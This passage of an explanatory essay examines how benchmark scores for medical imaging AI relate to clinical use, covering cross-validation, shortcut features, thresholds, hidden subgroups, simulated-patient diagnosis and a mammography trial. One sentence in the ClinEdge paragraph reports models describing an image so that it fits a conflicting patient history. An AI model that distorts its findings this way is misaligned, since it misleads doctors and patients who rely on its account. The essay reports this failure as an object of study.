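Here ω is the correlation between two trained models' errors on images used to test both, multiplied by the share of the data used for testing. If that share is 20 per cent and the errors are perfectly correlated, ω is 0.2 and 20 repetitions give a gain of 4.2. With the same share but a correlation of 0.25, ω is 0.05 and the gain is 10.3. In experiments on tissue images and online reviews, Eve and colleagues measured gains of up to about 11 after 20 repetitions. Repetition could therefore give some networks the eight- to tenfold increase that Christodoulou and colleagues call for without new images, but each network would have to be trained 20 times.

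More precise scores also make a correct ranking more likely, but they don't prove that the ranking is correct. Eve and colleagues found that significance tests within a single cross-validation run often missed real differences, and that adding repetitions did not fix this. The sample gain applies to the precision of one method's score, so the gain for a comparison between two methods may differ.

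Cross-validation also gives developers a more realistic estimate of how well their model will perform. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Buturović, 2026) compared it with a single validation set for choosing training settings. Five-fold cross-validation reduced the average error in the predicted test AUC by 0.116 with 100 chest X-rays and by 0.012 with 3,000. The final models performed about equally well, so the extra computation mainly made the performance estimate more accurate.

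Defenders of benchmarks can also point out that shared data make weak claims easier to expose. By training U-Mamba with and without its Mamba layers on the same public scans, Isensee and colleagues showed that its gain did not come from those layers. Large common tests, such as Touchstone's 5,160 scans from Johns Hopkins, can detect smaller differences than the tests in most papers can. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues for competitions and notes that rankings on Kaggle's public test data closely predicted those on hidden data. These are good arguments for larger tests with hidden labels, but they do not support claims based on a one-point lead on 62 scans.

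### What better statistics cannot repair

The difference between a benchmark score and a model's performance in a clinic has two parts:

score − clinic performance = (score − benchmark average) + (benchmark average − clinic performance).

The benchmark average is the score the model would get on unlimited images from the benchmark's own sources. Larger test sets and repeated splits bring the measured score closer to this average, but they don't reduce the gap between the average and the model's score at a clinic. That gap depends on how the clinic's patients, scanners and labels differ from the benchmark's. Ten times as many held-out images from TBX11K would have made the tuberculosis model's internal AUC more precise, but the model would have done just as badly at Shenzhen.

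Cross-validation can even increase confidence in a wrong answer. The classifier that used only file properties to detect pneumonia scored nearly perfectly in cross-validation within the training pool because every fold contained the same shortcut.

A benchmark ranking can still hold in the clinic if every model's score drops by about the same amount. That seems to have happened with the new ImageNet test set, and the TriALS winner also kept its lead on external scans. But Asare's six brain tumour networks scored nearly the same on internal images and diverged on external ones. Nobody could have told these cases apart in advance from the internal scores alone.

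Testing at other hospitals can show which of two models is better, but the number of hospitals limits the precision. If one model's lead over the other varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 3 points, its average lead across five hospitals has a standard error of at least 1.3 points, even if each hospital supplies thousands of patients. With the same variation, it would take about 25 hospitals to show that an average lead of one point is unlikely to be due to chance.

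## Does a high benchmark score show that a model is fit for clinical use?

A model can lead a benchmark, with enough test images and training runs to rule out luck, and still be unsuitable for a hospital. A hospital needs a model with high clinical validity, the degree to which its output is accurate and meaningful for the intended patients and decisions. The output should also improve care, but even accurate output won't do so if doctors ignore it or no treatment depends on it.

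### The argument from stand-ins

Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, make a broad case that competing for benchmark scores can mislead researchers. Reduced to steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. A benchmark uses stand-ins for the clinic. The test images stand in for the clinic's patients, the labels for what doctors need to know, the metric for the benefit to patients, and the threshold for the point at which doctors would act.
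2. Developers who compete for the score improve performance on the stand-ins.
3. The improvement carries over to the clinic only as far as the stand-ins hold.

If these steps are right, a high score alone cannot show that a model is fit for clinical use, because it does not measure whether the stand-ins are valid. A high-scoring model may still be excellent.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people make it their target. They apply it to academic publishing, which rewards new methods and record scores. As evidence that benchmarks influence what researchers study, they show that the share of AI cancer papers about the lung jumped in 2016, around the time of public lung-scan competitions, while the share in ordinary cancer research hardly changed. They also cite a review of 62 studies on machine learning for COVID-19, which found none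 with potential for clinical use.

### Do the patients and labels match the clinic?

Varoquaux and Cheplygina write that test patients must match the people the model will serve, whereas researchers usually test on a random part of the same collection that supplied the training data. They combined 478 studies on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and found that studies with more subjects tended to report lower accuracy. This was especially true of studies predicting whether a patient with mild symptoms will get worse, the question that matters most to clinics. They find the pattern worrying because larger studies are closer to everyday practice. Publication bias may explain part of the pattern, since small studies are more likely to score well by luck.

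However, among studies in the same data with many subjects, later ones were more accurate than earlier ones, so years of competing for higher scores apparently coincided with some real progress.

A benchmark can also contain a pattern that would not occur in a clinic. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, a comparison of networks for eye photographs, includes an audit of its own pooled dataset. All the images of diabetic eye disease came from a collection of images 1,024 pixels wide, while all those of the six other classes came from collections of images 512 pixels wide. Width alone was enough to distinguish diabetic eye disease from the other classes in 11,221 of 11,223 images.

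Accurate labels can still be too coarse for a clinical decision. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm*, trained a convolutional network to separate normal chest X-rays from those showing lung cancer, tuberculosis, pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Its median AUC on five new test sets was 0.979. When it classified abnormal X-rays by disease, it was right for 69 per cent of them overall, but for only 21 per cent of those with tuberculosis. The normal-or-abnormal label may be enough for deciding which X-rays a radiologist should read first, but not for deciding which patients to isolate.

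### Does a higher score mean more help for doctors?

*Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes a chest X-ray system in ordinary primary care. Its accuracy was 95 per cent and its specificity 98 per cent, but its sensitivity was only 48 per cent. If all three figures came from one pool of yes-or-no answers, about 6 per cent of the answers should have been "yes", and a system that always answered "no" would have been 94 per cent accurate.

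An average Dice score can hide failures. Suppose one model scores 90 per cent on every scan, while another scores 95 per cent on 19 scans out of 20 and zero on the last. The second model ranks higher, with an average of 90.25 per cent, although it misses the organ completely in one patient in twenty. Varoquaux and Cheplygina make the general point that robustness may matter more than an accurate outline.

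The metric is probably the easiest of the four stand-ins to improve, because researchers can calculate several metrics from the same predictions. Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting positive and negative predictive values, the shares of positive and negative results that are correct. But they add that no such measure shows whether using the model improves patients' care, which is what matters most to patients.

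### One threshold at five hospitals

A uniform shift in a model's scores can lead to harmful errors even though it leaves the AUC unchanged. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill ones. The AUC is then 0.92, and a threshold of 1 gives a sensitivity and specificity of 84 per cent each. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, if a new scanner adds the same amount to every score.

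| Change in every score | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 69% | 93% | 69 | 60 | 62 |
| None | 0.92 | 84% | 84% | 84 | 143 | 68 |
| +0.5 | 0.92 | 93% | 69% | 93 | 278 | 62 |
| +1 | 0.92 | 98% | 50% | 98 | 450 | 48 |

The last column comes from decision curve analysis, which Kelly and colleagues mention as a way to compare models by their consequences. If doctors would accept up to nine false alarms to find one more ill patient, each false alarm counts as a ninth of a case, and

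net benefit = ill patients flagged − (healthy patients flagged)/9.

A second model with an AUC of 0.90 and a well-chosen threshold would have a net benefit of 63, slightly more than the first model achieves after a shift of half a point in either direction. A poorly set threshold can therefore erase a benchmark lead of 0.02.

The specificities of 0.566 to 1.000 that Kelly and colleagues cite come from a study by Hwang and colleagues. Hwang's team set two thresholds using held-out X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, then applied both to five new test sets, each with about 100 normal X-rays and a similar number of abnormal ones.

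| Test set | AUC | Sensitivity at 0.16 | Specificity at 0.16 | Sensitivity at 0.46 | Specificity at 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, South Korea (the training hospital) | 0.983 | 0.913 | 1.000 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| B, South Korea | 0.979 | 0.973 | 0.880 | 0.945 | 0.980 |
| C, South Korea | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.970 | 0.878 |
| D, South Korea | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| E, France | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.566 | 0.918 | 0.848 |

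The model had the same AUC at hospitals B and C, but at the lower threshold it wrongly flagged 12 per cent of normal X-rays at B and 37 per cent at C. The higher threshold at C gave almost the same sensitivity and specificity as the lower threshold at B. The model apparently gave higher scores at C while ranking patients equally well, so using a higher threshold there would have removed most of the difference.

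The wide range in specificity may be due as much to the choice of patients as to the change of hospital. At the training hospital, specificity at the lower threshold was 0.750 in the original held-out test and 1.000 in the new one. Radiologists assembled the new test sets from patients who also had a CT scan to confirm a normal result.

More than half of the test X-rays were abnormal, which also makes the results look better than they would in practice. Of the X-rays flagged at the lower threshold, 92 per cent at B and 75 per cent at C were abnormal. If only 5 per cent of patients had one of the diseases, with the same sensitivity and specificity, these figures would fall to about 30 and 13 per cent. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that disease frequency in real clinics may differ greatly from that in their test sets.

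Some models report a probability, which may be poorly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20 per cent risk, 20 per cent have the disease. A model that is well calibrated where half the patients are ill will overestimate risk where only one in twenty is ill. A patient it puts at 50 per cent there has a risk of only 5 per cent, assuming the images are otherwise alike. Correcting the threshold or the probabilities helps much less when the model has also become worse at ranking patients by risk, as in the glaucoma study by Rahman and colleagues.

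### Failures hidden in a good average

A disease label often covers several conditions that look different and carry different risks. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term "hidden stratification" for subgroups that nobody has labelled but that affect a model's performance. If every subtype is compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC is

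AUC = w₁AUC₁ + w₂AUC₂ + …,

where w is each subtype's share of the ill patients. Suppose a dangerous subtype makes up 5 per cent of cases and has an AUC of 0.60, while the rest have 0.95. The overall AUC is 0.93, and a developer who looks only at that figure would have little reason to worry.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a serious example in the NIH chest X-rays. A network that detects collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. (The overall AUC is not the weighted average of the other two, so the comparison patients probably differed.) The network did worse on patients who had not yet been treated with a drain. Their lives may depend on a quick diagnosis, but they made up only a fifth of the cases.

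In a second example, a hip fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 found 98 per cent of all fractures but 90 per cent of subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so it missed about four of them. Poor performance on a hidden subgroup is not always important. For X-rays of the limbs, AUC was 0.76 for joint degeneration and 0.91 overall, but the researchers consider this difference unlikely to affect patients much.

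They describe three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can define and label subtypes in advance, but this is slow and limited to the subtypes they think of. A radiologist can look for a pattern in the model's errors, which is how they discovered the problem with drains. Software can also group similar images and compare error rates. This worked on the NIH data, where 84 per cent of the collapsed lungs in a group with few errors had drains, compared with 17 per cent in a group with many errors. It did not separate the subgroups in the limb X-rays.

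Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied a newer version of the third method to a network that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays. The method groups images by their embeddings from a general image model and by the network's own predictions. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across 15 groups found this way, but only from 0.39 to 0.60 across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex, race and the direction of the X-ray beam.

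The contrast is partly an artefact of the method, which uses the network's predictions and so can put most of the high-scoring images into one group, where sensitivity must be high and specificity low. The group with a sensitivity of 0.98 had a specificity of 0.02. It was also the only group with a statistically significant difference in AUC, and its AUC of 0.67 may be low because its images all had similar scores. A more useful finding is that the network detected about 10 per cent of enlarged hearts in a group made up largely of men with a high body mass index. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist instead of relying on the model.

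A model's performance can also differ widely between groups defined by recorded information, such as age. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the share of retinal disease cases that a model missed differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by only 3 points between men and women. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes tests on subgroups as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Such tests need care, because comparing 20 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level would produce one false alarm on average if there were no real differences, and tests can miss real failures in small groups.

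### A diagnostic system tested on simulated patients

Some newer benchmarks are closer to a doctor's work. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

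The size of the lead depends on the comparison. According to the South Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), physicians without reference materials solved 22 per cent of the 304 hard cases. Access to references therefore raised their score by 14 points. The report also cites a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that the study did not include the specialists or teams who would normally handle such cases.

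This test resembles clinical work more closely than a set of single-label images does, because the system has to decide what to find out. In the 2025 version, according to Medical Economics, each diagnostic decision also had a virtual cost, so ordering every possible test would count against the system. But the simulation draws its information from a written case, which doctors have already put into clear words. Real patients may forget a symptom, describe it vaguely or refuse a test. If the system orders a test that the original patient never had, the simulation has to withhold the result or make one up.

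Medical journal cases also nearly always involve an unusual disease, whereas many people who see a doctor have a minor illness that needs no tests. The emergency cases partly address this limitation, but neither set can show whether patients would have recovered sooner. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes.

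Tests on real patients' records remove some of these doubts. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on another *Science* study, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency patients. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested leading models on unusual cases from real patients and identified 18 recurring types of failure. For instance, when a patient's history conflicted with the image, models could describe the image in a way that fitted the history. *ClinEdge* selects difficult cases, so it does not measure how often these failures would occur among ordinary patients. In both studies, the patients' care had already ended, so the models' answers could not affect it. Microsoft has arranged a study with current patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

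### What a randomised trial can show

A randomised trial compares what happens to patients with and without the model. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Researchers randomly assigned each woman to have her mammogram read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. The remaining cancers were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings.

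Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so the difference between their results can be attributed to the use of AI. That difference includes the effect of radiologists following, ignoring or misunderstanding the software. Doctors in the trial could also examine women with suspicious results and wait for interval cancers in both groups. With old mammograms, researchers often cannot tell whether a spot marked by a model was cancer if nobody followed it up.

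Even so, the share of cancers found at screening is an indirect measure of better health. Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were the same size, these figures imply the following numbers for every 100 cancers in the group without AI.

| Group | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 74 | 26 | 100 |
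| Radiologists with AI | 95 | 23 | 118 |

AI support therefore found about 21 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 3 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 18 would probably have appeared after the next screening, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Kelly and colleagues warn that AI could find more early, less severe breast tumours and lead to more treatment with little benefit. The extra 21 would have raised the share of cancers found at screening to 78 per cent even if interval cancers had not fallen. Deaths and advanced cancers over a longer period would be better evidence.

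Earlier technology gives some reason for caution. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that computer aids for mammography, which the FDA approved in the late 1990s, led to more women being recalled for further tests without improving outcomes. They also cite a randomised trial that found no benefit for mothers or babies from software that interprets the baby's heart rate during labour.

A trial can also make a fair comparison at its own sites and still produce a result that doesn't hold in another country. The Swedish trial compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists. Its interim results showed a 44 per cent cut in reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer (2026). Where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support might improve detection more but would save less work. Other scanners could shift the software's scores, as in the threshold example,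 and radiologists with different training might respond to the software differently.

### Benchmarks as a first filter

Nobody could run a trial of this size for every new model. Varoquaux and Cheplygina write that trials should come only after thorough evaluation on historical data, because a trial changes patients' treatment. A benchmark can provide part of that evaluation in a few hours without putting anyone at risk.

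Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models are good enough for a clinic, and a benchmark passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the others. It leaves 36 models to study further instead of 100, but only 9 of the 36 are good. A second test with the same pass rates and independent errors would leave about 8 good models and 8 others. But if both datasets contain the same shortcut, most of the unsuitable models that passed the first test will also pass the second. This is a reason to choose a second test from a different source, with different labels if possible.

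Selecting models by benchmark score can also reject good ones. In the Cambridge chest X-ray study by Fytas and colleagues, the choice of labels greatly changed how the models ranked, so a team that took only the top-ranked model forward could easily discard a better one.

A study of doctors using the model can be a step between a benchmark and a clinical trial. Hwang and colleagues had 15 physicians read X-rays without the model and then reconsider them with its output. Sensitivity rose from 70 to 84 per cent for physicians who were not radiologists, and from 88 to 92 per cent for chest specialists. Some of the gain may come from the second reading itself, because no comparison group reread the X-rays without the model. The X-rays also came from hospital A, where the model had raised no false alarms.

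### Local testing and monitoring

A hospital deciding whether to use a model learns more from testing it on its own patients than from one external test elsewhere. Hwang and colleagues' results from hospital B would have poorly predicted the number of false alarms at hospital C. Kelly and colleagues recommend that each healthcare provider build a test set that reflects its usual mix of patients and withhold it from developers. Axis Imaging News' *Radiology AI models show diagnostic discrepancies across groups* reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also want hospitals to evaluate models on their own patients, and to train them on local data where possible.

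The drawback of local testing is the number of patients it requires. To measure a sensitivity of about 90 per cent to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 ill patients. If 5 per cent of its patients are ill, it needs a test set of about 2,800 patients. Measuring sensitivity with the same precision for a subtype that makes up 6 per cent of cases would take about 46,000. The primary care test that found a sensitivity of 48 per cent had a confidence interval from 30 to 66 per cent, which corresponds to only about 30 positive cases. Local tests are therefore good for setting a threshold and detecting large failures, but hospitals would have to pool their results to find failures on rare subtypes. External tests also remain useful for deciding which models are worth testing locally.

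The result of a single local test also goes out of date. Kelly and colleagues point out that patients and clinical practice change over time, and that introducing a model may itself change practice. They recommend measuring performance continually and retraining the model when performance declines.

Hospitals can do some monitoring before they know the diagnoses by counting how many patients the model flags. In the threshold example, the model flags 227 of 1,000 patients at first and 371 after every score rises by half a point, so hospitals could detect the change. But the count also rises to 295 if the share of ill patients doubles to 20 per cent, which may need no correction. If the model began to miss all the patients with a rare subtype that affects 6 in 1,000, the count would fall from 227 to about 222. That is well within chance variation, so hospitals would be unlikely to notice the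 failure. Bissoto and colleagues' method can assign new patients to subgroups without a diagnosis, but measuring accuracy within those subgroups still requires one.

The diagnoses used for monitoring should also be made independently of the model. If radiologists see the model's output before they write their reports, they may repeat its mistakes, and labels taken from those reports will make the model look more accurate than it is. A hospital can reduce this problem by having radiologists read a random sample of images without seeing the output.
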